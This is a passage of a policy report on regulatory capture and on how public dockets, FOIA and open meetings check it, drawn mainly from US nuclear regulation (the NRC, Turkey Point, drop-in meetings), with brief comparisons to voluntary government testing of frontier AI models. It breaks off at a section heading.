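# Public dockets and open proceedings as checks on regulatory capture, from nuclear regulation to AI testing

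## Regulatory capture and how openness might check it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses its influence to steadily shift regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Commentators and scholars have blamed it for compliant railway commissions, protected airlines, oil spills and the financial crisis of 2007–2009, often on thin evidence. One old remedy is to require regulators to let outsiders read company filings, attend hearings and see what inspectors found. This remedy rests on the assumption that much capture depends on secrecy.

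Regulation of civilian nuclear power in the United States has been open in this way for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has seats for five commissioners, licenses reactors, inspects them and can order an owner to make a repair or shut down. Government testing of advanced AI is much newer and mostly confidential. In the United States, a centre in the Commerce Department does this work. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026, but this report uses its earlier abbreviation, CAISI. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both test frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time), sometimes before release. A civilian reactor cannot legally run without an NRC licence, and its owner has to let inspectors in. The two AI institutes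 test by agreement, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to provide its model.

### What counts as capture

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, gave the idea of regulatory capture its best-known form in a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He was attacking the view that governments regulate to correct market failures. Regulation, he wrote, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*). Carrigan and Coglianese note that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article. According to Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Stigler's reasoning drew on Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, in which a few firms that each have a great deal to gain will organise, while millions of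 consumers with a few dollars each at stake mostly won't.

Fifty years later, an essay in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, also object to its method. Stigler told researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it, but every regulation redistributes money, so a search for winners always finds some. The evidence for capture can also be weak. In a much-quoted letter of 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would in time come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter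 and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested lawyer expected them to.

Their own definition requires that regulation bend away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", and that it do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture therefore has three things to show:

- an account of the public interest specific enough that someone could prove it wrong;
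- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

For the first of these, Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that researchers might use the statutes Congress has passed. This approach suits the NRC, whose governing law charges it with protecting public health and safety. It helps less where no statute sets a standard that an AI model must meet.

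Carpenter and Moss admit that their three tests are strict enough that they may miss real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct airline regulator, comes closest to meeting all three, but even there they have doubts about the third. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, calling it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new agency. Stigler worried about firms that use regulation to keep rivals out, whereas much of the recent alarm concerns what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Corrosive capture is the relevant kind for reactors and AI models.

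Capture is easy to confuse with bribery, honest agreement and understaffing. Bribery can be a tool of capture, but capture needs no crime. Laffont and Tirole regard cash bribes as uncommon and list subtler means: the hope of a later job with the firm or its lawyers, personal friendships, a company's tact in not criticising the agency in public, and pressure through elected officials whose campaigns the industry helps to fund. According to *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), economists often treat bribes and promised jobs as substitutes, which suggests that a ban on one may push firms toward the other. If a company argues that a rule does no good, and the agency drops the rule after its engineers check the argument and find it sound, the industry has gained but no capture has taken place. Understaffing can also look like capture, because an agency with four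 inspectors for forty sites will miss things that a captured agency would have chosen to overlook.

To an outsider, all of these can look the same, as a repair that didn't happen. To tell them apart, someone has to know who asked for what, who checked it and why the agency agreed, and most of that evidence is in files. Opening those files can clear an agency of wrongdoing as well as reveal it.

### A quiet accommodation

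In a hypothetical case, an inspector finds a crack in the casing of a reactor's backup cooling pump in March. The rules give the owner thirty days to replace the casing or shut down. Replacing it also requires a shutdown, so the owner would much rather wait until the reactor stops for refuelling in October. A company manager calls the agency's regional office, where he knows people, and an official there agrees to the delay. The published inspection report describes the pump as "under evaluation". No money changes hands, and the people who live nearby don't know that there was a deadline or that the official let the owner miss it.

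This is a quiet accommodation, a concession to a regulated company (such as a delay, a waiver or a softened finding) that outsiders cannot see or contest. The concession may be justified. Perhaps two other pumps can do the same job and waiting seven months adds almost no risk. A public docket is the official file of a case or facility, containing what people submitted, asked, answered and decided. If the company had requested the delay in writing, with its engineering analysis attached, and the agency had put its questions and answer in a public docket, the delay would have been an ordinary regulatory decision. A sceptical outside engineer could then have checked the claim about the other two pumps.

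A single phone call of this kind isn't capture under the stricter definition, which requires a pattern. Many such calls might be, but accommodations made quietly are very hard to count.

### What silence is worth

The standard model of why an official would say yes comes from Laffont and Tirole (1991), the published version of their 1988 paper. It has three parties, a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress, which pays them, does not. The agency has the staff and expertise to find out, and sometimes succeeds. It then has hard evidence, which it can pass on or hide by claiming that it found nothing, but cannot forge. If Congress learns that costs are low, it pays the firm no more than those costs. Otherwise, a low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one and keep the difference. Economists call this surplus a rent, and it is the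 most the firm would spend to keep the agency quiet.

Call the rent R. Favours are a clumsy currency, since a dinner or a vague promise of a job costs the firm more than it is worth to the official, so let each dollar of benefit to the agency cost the firm 1 + λ dollars. Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it a bonus b for a report that hurts the firm, provided that

(1 + λ) × b ≥ R.

With a rent of $9 million and λ = 2, the bonus has to be at least $3 million. Bonuses cost taxpayers money, so Congress also reduces the rent, R, by giving firms that appear to have high costs a contract with weaker incentives to economise. In the solution that Laffont and Tirole derive, no favours are exchanged, and the harm comes instead from the bonus, weaker cost control and higher prices. They write that visible collusion is probably only the tip of the iceberg, and that the larger, hidden part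 consists of the rules that exist to prevent it.

In this model, an interest group can buy only the agency's silence, so the groups with power over the outcome are those that gain when Congress knows less. Consumers who want cheap and plentiful output gain from disclosure, so they have nothing to buy. An environmental group that wants less output may, like the firm, prefer Congress uninformed, and Laffont and Tirole call the two "objective accomplices".

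Their hidden fact is good news about costs, while the crack in the pump is bad news about safety, and their model has no outsider who might stumble on the truth. A small variant with invented numbers covers both changes. Suppose that repairing the pump now costs the owner $12 million more than repairing it in October, mostly in lost electricity sales. Let p be the probability that outsiders detect the concealment soon afterwards. If they do, the owner has to make the repair at once after all and loses another $8 million in fines and extra downtime. Silence is then worth, in millions,

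12 × (1 − p) − 8 × p = 12 − 20p.

Suppose also that each dollar of benefit to the officials costs the owner three dollars, and that exposure would do the officials harm equivalent to $2 million, through ruined careers and hostile hearings.

| Chance of detection (p) | Value of silence to the owner | Most the officials could gain | Officials' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12.0m | $4.0m | $0 |
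| 10% | $10.0m | $3.3m | $0.2m |
| 30% | $6.0m | $2.0m | $0.6m |
| 50% | $2.0m | $0.7m | $1.0m |
| 60% | $0 | $0 | $1.2m |

The bargain stops paying once p passes about 46%, well before silence becomes worthless to the owner, so outsiders can prevent it without catching most concealments. This result depends heavily on the penalties. Without the $8 million and the $2 million, exposure would lower the value of silence but would not end the practice of buying it. Silence would still be worth $6 million to the owner when p is 50%, and some bargain would pay at any p below 100%.

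Laffont and Tirole take the agency's chance of discovering the truth as given, and so does the pump example. But an agency that expects every finding to become public may look less hard, and a company may show it less. An inspector with legal powers can try to obtain what the company withholds, but a tester who depends on the company's consent may end up with nothing to publish.

### Fire alarms

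Someone has to detect capture. In the main version of Laffont and Tirole's model, better-organised outsiders only make things worse, because the agency could collude with them too. In a footnote, they allow that this may reverse if consumers act as watchdogs who bring in information and check on the agency. Political scientists call this "fire-alarm" oversight.

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, contrasted "police patrol" oversight with "fire alarm" oversight. On patrol, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With a fire alarm, they set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agency and complain, then wait for complaints. According to McCubbins in *Abdication or Delegation?*, fire alarms appeal to legislators because they spend little time, hear only about trouble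 that some constituent minds, and can take credit for fixing it. He finds much of this system in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires federal agencies to give notice before they adopt a policy, take comments and tie their decisions to the evidence. Public proceedings and the rules against ex parte contact (private dealings between one side and the decision-makers) make secret deals riskier. A constituent who dislikes what is going on can call a member of Congress at any stage.

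To raise an alarm about a regulator, people need access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help with collective action, according to Magazinnik (2020) in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides. In a technical field, this means readable records, skilled readers and a body able to act.

Records do little without readers. A stress calculation for a pump casing means nothing to most of the people who live near the pump. 

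Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking state press follow them less closely. As a result, the civil-society check that commentators praise at the federal level is often missing in the states.

Reading a docket also achieves little if nobody can act on what readers find. Congress normally needs both chambers and the president to overturn an agency's decision, so an agency that pleases just one of them can, as McCubbins concedes, withstand complaints. A court or the agency's own commissioners may have to act instead. McCubbins is less concerned about who takes part. He reasons that diffuse groups that fail to participate seldom become an electoral force, so legislators can safely ignore them. But that does not help the reactor's neighbours. Elaborate procedures also favour whoever can afford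 lawyers, and an industry can flood a docket with its own filings.

Another worry is that openness will lead people to object to the wrong decisions. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that decisions become biased and inconsistent when overseers rely on signals too coarse for the complexity of the subject. Stephenson and Gersen (2023), in *Over-Accountability*, describe a related problem: even a perfectly rational public, if it has imperfect information, will sometimes reward bad decisions and punish good ones, and accountability then makes officials behave worse. Suppose the October delay was safe. If the neighbours learn only that the reactor ran for seven months with a cracked pump, the official who allowed it will look reckless, and next time she may order an unnecessary shutdown to protect herself. This objection is strong against partial disclosure but weaker against a file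 that includes the engineering, provided that someone competent reads it.

### Five things that can be open

"Openness" covers at least five separate things, and a regulator can open some while it keeps others shut. In the pump case they would be these:

- The rules: the thirty-day limit for a cracked casing. Without it nobody can tell that October is late.
- The company's submissions: its request for more time and the calculations behind it.
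- The deliberation: the agency's internal argument, in meetings, memos and votes, including any engineer who objected.
- The findings: what the inspector saw, how long the crack was and how much it mattered for safety.
- The reasons for the decision: the agency's account of why it said yes.

It matters that reasons and findings are published together. Without the findings, readers have no facts to test the reasons against, however well written they are, and without the reasons, readers may make the misjudgement that Stephenson and Gersen describe. Open deliberation is the most likely of the five to reveal pressure from a company, but also the most likely to make officials guarded about what they write down.

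AI testing has rough equivalents. The rules would say what a model must not be able to do or what safeguards it needs. The submissions would be the developer's own test results and the access it gives testers, and the findings would be what the testers got the model to do. The reasons are harder to match, because an institute that tests by agreement grants no licence and so may have no formal decision to explain. The company decides whether to release the model, which is the choice that matters to the public.

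It also matters whether an agency publishes records routinely or only releases them when someone asks. Requests are covered by the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966. Anyone may request a federal agency's records without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The exemptions include classified material, some internal deliberation and confidential commercial information. A requester who is refused can sue. People have used FOIA to obtain many records that no agency would have published unprompted, but it works best for those who already suspect that a record exists. The reactor's neighbours, who have never heard of the crack, would not know to ask, and the phone call that moved the deadline to October may have left no record.

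## The NRC's public document system

The NRC publishes most of its licensing correspondence without waiting for a request. When a reactor's owner writes to ask for a licence change, the letter normally goes into ADAMS, the Agencywide Documents Access and Management System, and anyone can search the public part online. According to the NRC's *ADAMS Public Documents*, the agency has released more than 3 million full-text documents there since November 1, 1999, and adds several hundred each day. A separate library lists over 2 million earlier records, most of them from 1980 or later.

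### From the company's letter to the public file

A company files a document "on the docket" by sending it formally to the NRC under the reactor's docket number. The agency's current rule, *§ 2.390 Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* (published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules), makes final NRC records public unless one of nine exemptions applies. These records include letters to and from the agency about granting, changing or enforcing a licence. The exemptions closely follow those in FOIA.

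One exemption from disclosure covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A company must request it when submitting the document, mark every affected page and state its grounds beside each passage. It must also attach an affidavit (a sworn statement) from an officer or senior manager. The affidavit must describe the harm that disclosure would do and address whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether companies customarily do so, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether it is available in public sources. If the company does none of this, the NRC may publish the document, since it has no duty to search unmarked pages for secrets.

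The NRC can publish even a genuine trade secret if it judges that the public's right to know the basis and effects of its decision outweighs the competitive harm. If it rejects a company's request to withhold a document, it gives reasons and a date for publication. The company can ask for the document back unless the NRC has already based a decision on it or someone has requested it under FOIA.

If the NRC agrees to withhold some material, it still releases the rest. Under the rule, companies must put confidential material in a separate document as far as possible, and NRC guidance allows staff to release a record once they have redacted the sensitive parts. Opponents in a licensing hearing may be able to read the withheld pages under a protective order.

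The system has gaps. The Commission can waive the affidavit, and letters about a plant's physical security get the same protection as commercial secrets. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC also removed many documents it had already published. Internal memos can stay closed for 25 years, so the agency's deliberation is much harder to see than a company's submissions or the reasons for a decision.

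The NRC now releases documents faster than it did in the paper era, when they typically took about 14 working days to reach its public reading room. In January 2000, the agency set a goal of three working days for ADAMS, but soon extended it to five. The NRC explained that the public had sometimes seen its letters before the recipients had, and that staff needed more time to check incoming documents for proprietary or private material. New documents are now searchable on the day the agency publishes them, but it still has to screen them first.

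### Four degrees at Turkey Point

Turkey Point, a plant in Miami-Dade County, Florida, has two reactors that draw their cooling water from 168 miles of canals. In 2014, its licence required both to begin shutting down if that water averaged more than 100°F. That June, the temperature came close to the limit because algae were making the canals shed heat less effectively.

On July 10, the owner, Florida Power & Light, asked the NRC to raise the limit to 104°F. *License Amendment Request No. 231, Application to Revise Technical Specifications* (Kiley, 2014) explained that the company planned to treat the algae gradually over several weeks and wanted to avoid a shutdown in the meantime. The company offered to check the temperature every six hours whenever it passed 100°F. Like the imaginary owner of the cracked pump, it wanted a safety limit relaxed so that it could keep running. But it asked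 in writing, under penalty of perjury, with its engineering argument attached. An outsider could learn from the letter what the concession was, who wanted it and why.

A week later, the company also asked the NRC to treat its request as an emergency, which would have allowed approval without first giving the public notice or a chance to comment or seek a hearing. The staff refused because they decided there was time to publish a notice, and they used a less drastic procedure for urgent cases. The agency's decision, NRC's *Turkey Point Nuclear Generating Unit Nos. 3 and 4* (2014), records both the emergency request and the refusal. The notice, NRC's *Florida Power & Light Company; Turkey Point Nuclear Generating Units 3 and 4* (2014), appeared on July 30 and invited comments and requests for a hearing.

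Meanwhile, the staff sent questions in eight emails between July 18 and August 3. One question concerned HX3/HX4, the computer program the company had used to show that its heat exchangers could carry away enough heat after an accident. The plant's existing safety analysis relied on a different program, GOTHIC. Klett (2014), in *Turkey Point 3 and 4 Request for Additional Information*, asked whether the company was replacing the old method and, if so, how it justified the new assumptions. She also asked it to run the old model with the water at 104°F. An owner that can't meet a limit under one calculation may meet it under another, so accepting the new method could in itself have been a concession, and one that a casual reader would have missed. Margins were also thin, with the latest accident analysis predicting a peak pressure of 53.9 pounds per square inch in the building around each reactor,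 which was designed for 55.

Florida Power & Light replied in seven letters. Its July 29 letter, *License Amendment Request No. 231, Application to Revise Ultimate Heat Sink Temperature* (2014), answered more questions and supplemented the application. The supplement widened the request, so the NRC placed a second notice in local newspapers.

The NRC approved the amendment on August 8. The company got the 104°F it had requested, but it had to check the temperature every hour above 100°F, rather than every six hours as it had offered, and test the heat exchangers every 14 days. In its original application, the company had stated that it was making no new commitments. The safety evaluation, which sets out the staff's technical reasoning, lists the emails and letters with their ADAMS numbers. Outsiders can use the list to trace how the conditions became stricter or to look for questions the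 staff dropped.

It was harder for the public to contest any of this than to see it. The review took 29 days, and approval came nine days after the first public notice. In a case that moves so fast, a five-day wait for documents uses up much of the time. In a further notice on August 14, the NRC offered the public a chance to request a hearing on an amendment that had already taken effect.

After several people asked about the higher limit, a reviewer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the nuclear industry, went through the owner's paperwork in the file. According to the group's *Turkey Point Nuclear Plant in Hot Water*, the change would have little or no effect on safety margins. That conclusion is more reassuring from a frequent critic than it would have been from the company or the NRC. Thomas Saporito attached the company's letters to his petition asking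 the NRC to take enforcement action against the plant.

### What stays off the docket

Senior executives of nuclear companies can ask to meet privately with senior NRC managers, in visits the agency calls "drop-ins". NRC policy limits these visits to general exchanges of information not directly connected to a particular decision, and exempts them from the notice and summary required for a public meeting. Commissioners set their own policies for such visits.

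The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Drop-In Meeting Policies and Procedures* (2022) examined drop-in meetings, partly because of a disputed appeal. In 2015, NRC staff had decided that a company needed to make changes at two of its plants. The company appealed and lost, but in 2016 the NRC's top manager overturned the staff's decision on the advice of a second review panel. FOIA requests then revealed that company executives had visited headquarters many times during the appeal, and that some of these visits were drop-ins. Critics feared that the executives had used the drop-ins to argue their case, but without public summaries they had little way to check.

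The auditors looked for signs of favours in more than 300 briefing packages, which staff had prepared for drop-ins and site visits by commissioners and senior headquarters officials between 2018 and 2021. They identified the most frequent visitors and compared the dates and topics of their meetings, month by month, with the public record of licensing, inspection and enforcement. They found no pattern of favourable decisions after frequent visits. This is fair evidence against routine favours at the top of the agency, though the packages show what people expected to discuss, not what they said. The auditors could not make the same check at lower levels, where managers kept few records of calls and visits.

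NRC managers defended drop-in visits as a way to hear about business conditions, upcoming projects and problems with the agency's own procedures. Some staff thought the NRC could regulate well without the visits. The auditors recommended that the agency publish an explanation of the visits and the controls on them, but did not propose a ban. NRC managers promised the NRC's Office of the Inspector General that they would publish the explanation by the end of September 2023. An undated page from the office still lists the recommendation as open.

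Companies and NRC staff also show each other unfinished documents. NRC's *Regulatory Audits* (2019), an instruction to licensing staff, discourages them from requesting or accepting a company's drafts during an audit, and tells them to keep all communications if anyone has requested a hearing or might do so. It allows staff, with a manager's approval, to tell a company about their initial positions, inspection findings or enforcement plans in order to check facts, discuss costs and alternatives, or get a problem fixed sooner. These purposes are sensible, but the disclosures also let the company dispute a finding before the public knows it exists, and the final version need not show what changed.

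This also happened at Turkey Point, where Czaya emailed the NRC's project manager a draft supplement on the morning of July 29 and the company formally submitted the supplement with that day's date (Czaya, 2014, *Turkey Point UHS LAR Draft Supplement*). The draft is now in ADAMS, but under a 2015 number, so outsiders probably couldn't see it during the review. The NRC is sometimes more open. In January 2020, the company building a new reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia gave the NRC a draft request to change the gap required beside a wall to allow for movement in an earthquake. The draft went into ADAMS, and the formal request followed three weeks later.

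**Company-run portals.** Staff often want to see detailed calculations that a company keeps but does not have to submit. Under the same 2019 instruction, they can read them on a company-run website. The NRC tells the company to block downloading and copying, and one stated purpose is to keep the documents from becoming official agency records. Any document in an NRC employee's possession is open to a FOIA request, even if it is not on the docket, but staff never possess a page they can only view.

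The instruction requires staff to publish a plan for the audit, with sensitive parts redacted, and afterwards to write a summary listing the documents they examined. The summary is due within 90 days, or before the decision if that comes sooner. If it involves sensitive information, staff must also prepare a public version. Anything they rely on for a decision must go on the docket, but staff decide what counts as relied on, and a calculation that reassured a reviewer may shape a decision without appearing in it. Outsiders can then see the calculation's title in the summary but can't check its numbers.

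Opponents of the Vogtle change had a problem of this kind. Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's *BREDL Reply to Answers of SNC and NRC* (2020) reports that the group had filed a FOIA request for the data and calculations, including the NRC audit team's analysis. The group argued that it needed them to assess the change fully.

A good argument for portals is that they let reviewers see far more than companies would willingly put in a public file. If the NRC docketed every page its staff looked at, companies would have reason to show the staff fewer pages.

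### Too much to read

A docket can also be too large for outsiders to follow. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this problem "information capture". An industry can fill a docket with technical material that only it can afford to read, and little in administrative law discourages it from filing more. Opponents then give up, even though all the material is public.

In 2011, Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters published a study of ninety Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. They used the agency's files to count its informal contacts with outside groups. During the long period before the EPA published its proposals for public comment, contacts with industry outnumbered those with public-interest groups by more than a hundred to one.

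The EPA had good reason to talk to the companies more than to anyone else, because they knew the most about the equipment it was regulating. A count of calls and meetings is not enough to establish that the companies influenced a rule or made it worse. The count was possible only because the EPA had kept records of its contacts, which the NRC's managers often failed to do for drop-ins.

The NRC's inspector general accepts part of Wagner's argument. The 2022 audit describes many of the agency's subjects as so technical that non-experts struggle to participate meaningfully. It adds that regulators and companies that talk constantly can come to agree on which issues matter, even if they disagree about solutions and no capture has occurred.

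Turkey Point doesn't fit Wagner's description, because the application ran to about twenty pages and one experienced reader could judge the main claim. But a four-degree change to a single limit is an easy case. An application for a whole reactor design can run to thousands of pages, and few groups outside the industry can pay engineers to read them. Portals leave outsiders with less to read because some calculations stay with the company, but outsiders can't check those calculations.

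### Reactors outside the docket

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", which requires a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations and guidance. The NRC had been updating its FOIA rules since 2024 and made that work part of the larger revision (NRC, 2026). It amended section 2.390 in November 2025 and published the new FOIA rules on March 6, 2026. In July 2026, section 2.390 still contained the presumption of release, the affidavit requirement and the balancing test.

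A sharper break came at the Department of Energy, which has long regulated its own small group of research and defence reactors. In another executive order of May 2025, the president told the department to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of running them by July 4, 2026. The resulting Reactor Pilot Program covers commercial designs, which companies normally take to the NRC, and some of the reactors are on sites outside the government's laboratories.

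According to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), the department rewrote its safety orders for these reactors during the autumn and winter and shared them with the companies but not the public. NPR's reporters obtained more than a dozen of the orders. The department had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, and condensed seven security directives of more than 500 pages into one of 23. It had also replaced a prohibition on most radioactive discharges into public sewers with a recommendation that companies avoid them.

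The department replied that it had removed unnecessary burdens without endangering safety, had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort", and expected to publish the orders later in the year. The copies NPR saw were marked "Approved" and had no draft marking. Some outside experts saw merit in parts of the rewrite. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the department's nuclear energy office, thought it was reasonable to reconsider a long-standing rule that operators keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. But she wanted a public discussion of the looser environmental rules, and asked why the department could show the orders to companies but not to everyone else.

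The secrecy was apparently legal. The department can change its orders without public notice or comment, although it had usually posted them in a public database. In the same month as NPR's report, it published a plan to relax some worker-safety rules for the programme. The law required it to publish that plan because those rules are federal regulations.

The department has since posted the orders. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the department announced this in February, a month after the first story, in reply to a FOIA request from NPR. The request worked, but the reporters who made it already had copies of the orders.

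For several months, companies worked under relaxed safety rules that the public could not read. This fits the definition of a quiet accommodation, on a much larger scale than a delayed repair. It does not by itself prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because a presidential deadline drove the rewrite and NPR's reports do not establish that the companies caused it.

Publishing the orders made the rules public, but not the reviews that apply them. About a dozen experts on loan from the NRC have been helping the department with those reviews, yet the NRC's docketing rules do not cover the programme. NPR obtained an unpublished memo that assigns each company a "Concierge Team" of officials who report directly to the energy secretary and help speed up its application. The department said that the teams have no authority over safety reviewers. At Turkey Point, an outsider could have checked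 a claim like that by reading the staff's questions and the company's answers.

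## Open Commission meetings and public licensing hearings

ADAMS is less useful for learning how the commissioners reach decisions, but the public can watch their meetings and read their votes. An outsider who wants to contest a licence must be admitted to a hearing, where the company has to answer the challenge.

### What the Sunshine Act requires

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 covers about 50 federal agencies. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, says in *Government in the Sunshine Act* that the law applies only to agencies run by a group of members, most of them presidential appointees confirmed by the Senate. The NRC qualifies, but CAISI does not, because it is an office inside a department headed by a single secretary.

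An agency must announce a meeting's time, place and subject at least a week ahead, unless a majority of members votes that the business cannot wait. Anyone may watch an open meeting, but the Act gives no right to speak. Members can close a meeting only under one of ten exemptions, most of which resemble those in FOIA, and only by a recorded majority vote of the whole membership. Within a day of that vote, they must publish how each member voted, a written explanation and a list of the people they expect to attend. The agency must record or transcribe most closed meetings in full and release whatever the exemptions don't cover. Detailed minutes are enough for a few kinds of closed meeting, including those about lawsuits and formal hearings.

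Unlike FOIA, the Sunshine Act has no general exemption for internal deliberation, because Congress wanted the public to see how agency heads deliberate. In 1982, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could not use an exemption for premature disclosure to close its budget discussions. But the Act's remedies are weak. A court can order an agency to release a transcript or to obey the Act in the future. According to ACUS, no court has ever reversed an agency's decision because the agency violated the Act.

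### The long dispute over "meeting"

These duties apply only to a "meeting", which the Act defines as deliberations among enough members to act for the agency, if those deliberations "determine or result in the joint conduct or disposition of official agency business". At the NRC, three commissioners are enough.

In 1977, partly on the Justice Department's advice, the NRC decided that this covered any discussion of its business among three commissioners. The agency later explained in the Federal Register (1999) that three of them could not even talk about work over coffee. A commissioner could bring only one colleague to a private technical briefing, so the others had to arrange their own, according to NRC's *Commission Moves to Revise Rules Governing Private Versus Public Meetings* (1999).

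The Supreme Court took a narrower view in 1984, in *FCC v. ITT World Communications*. Members of the Federal Communications Commission had attended conferences with their European counterparts, hoping to persuade them to accept more competition in overseas telecommunications. ITT, which opposed the new competitors, argued that the public had a right to attend. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the Act covers discussions that "effectively predetermine official actions", meaning those focused enough on particular proposals that members are likely to form "reasonably firm positions". Background discussions that clarify issues could stay private.

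In May 1985, the NRC copied the Court's wording into its rule and put it into effect before anyone could comment. After complaints from Congress, it promised to hold no private discussions until it had adopted procedures for monitoring them and keeping minutes. It never adopted those procedures. In 1987, the House voted to deny the NRC money for meetings under the new rule, but the Senate did not. The American Bar Association endorsed the Court's definition that year and advised agencies to keep notes or recordings of planned discussions. The NRC continued to apply the old definition for 14 years after changing its rule.

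Commissioners McGaffigan and Merrifield then proposed using the 1985 rule, noting in a memo that its main opponent had since left Congress. The Commission agreed in February 1999. Vietti-Cook (1999) recorded the conditions in *Sunshine Act Practices*: the NRC would not close any meetings it was then holding in public, and for six months it would note the date, subject and participants of each scheduled private discussion.

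Supporters of the change argued that the Act had stopped commissioners from thinking together. ACUS had concluded in 1984 that one of the Act's clearest effects was a loss of collegiality. In 1995, thirteen current and former commissioners from four other agencies wrote that members almost always reached their conclusions without deliberating together. On this view, a five-member commission turns into five separate offices, and power moves to the chairman and the staff. The NRC's commissioners wanted to be able to discuss how well the agency was doing and what it might face in ten years. The complaint is plausible, but much of the evidence came from officials whom the Act had inconvenienced. Even the bar association expected private discussions to have only a "slight" effect on collegiality.

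The NRC's *Government in the Sunshine Act Regulations* responds to nine public comments. Eight opposed the change, and the ninth, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, supported it. Critics argued that commissioners could not know in advance when a casual conversation would lead to firm positions, and that without full records no court could check whether it had. The NRC replied that commissioners would end a discussion if it came too close to a decision. It accepted that the public's concern about nuclear safety might justify extra openness, but thought the same concern made good deliberation more important.

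Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts pointed out that nothing in the rule barred the full Commission from meeting the Nuclear Energy Institute off the record. The NRC's general counsel conceded in *Comments on NRC's Sunshine Act Notice* (Cyr, 1999) that the agency's notice had been unclear on this. The NRC then promised to exclude licensees and industry groups from such meetings and admit only federal officials and a few others without a stake, such as foreign or state regulators. It made that promise in a notice but did not add it to the definition in NRC's *§ 9.101 Definitions*, which does not limit who may attend.

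Companies could already reach the whole Commission through drop-in visits to one commissioner at a time, which the Act does not cover because no quorum is present. Even the strict reading of 1977 kept three commissioners from discussing the news over coffee but let each of them listen to a reactor owner alone, which seems backward if the aim is to prevent capture.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the rule and lost in July 2000. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Garland (2000) wrote for the appeals court that the group's arguments about the Act "would give us some pause" if the court were free to decide the question afresh. Commissioners who formally review their agency's successes and failures do seem to be conducting official business together, even if they decide nothing. But the NRC had copied the Supreme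 Court's definition word for word, and the appeals court had to accept that definition.

The court could not make the NRC keep minutes either, because Supreme Court precedent bars judges from adding procedures that Congress has not required. The NRC assured the court that commissioners would discuss specific pending matters, such as licences and reactor restarts, only in meetings held under the Act. The NRC's *Internal Commission Procedures* still lists a form for recording private discussions, which suggests that some record-keeping continued after the six-month trial.

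### Votes on paper

Commissioners often decide without meeting. The Secretary's office sends each of them a staff paper with an electronic vote sheet, and each commissioner's office returns a signed copy, as NRC's *Chapter III* (2016) explains. Courts have accepted this practice, called notation voting, since 1978. If the commissioners never deliberate together, there is no meeting to open to the public. For some decisions, they also hold a public "affirmation" session, but the procedures in NRC (2011) provide a template for announcing the result of votes already cast in writing, so the audience hears the outcome but none of the argument.

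The public can instead read the NRC's staff papers, which the agency releases as a general policy, and the commissioners' votes and written views. NRC's *Commission Voting Records* contains these votes and views going back to 1997. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026), from January, includes each commissioner's vote sheet on a proposal to revise the agency's reactor oversight programme.

The dissents in these records can be blunt. In 2021, Commissioner Jeff Baran voted against a proposed rule on dismantling closed reactors. According to RadWaste Monitor, his published dissent contrasted two processes, one in which the NRC makes key decisions and the public has a say, and one in which industry holds the power. In 2012, the NRC licensed two new reactors at Vogtle over the dissent of its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, who refused to approve them without a binding obligation to apply the lessons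 of the Fukushima accident before the reactors began operating. Even readers who disagree with both men can learn from these dissents what the majority was willing to accept.

Outsiders can also look for patterns in the votes. Sen. Markey's office (2011) compiled a list of votes that Jaczko had lost alone. In one, from September 2010, the other four commissioners supported ending separate Commission votes on requests to put emergency centres far from reactors. Companies had proposed centralised sites hundreds of miles away. The list shows that Jaczko was isolated and that, in this case, the majority favoured a change that would help companies. It does not establish that the industry caused the votes, and Markey was not a neutral reader, since Jaczko had once worked for him.

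### Whether an audience distorts the argument

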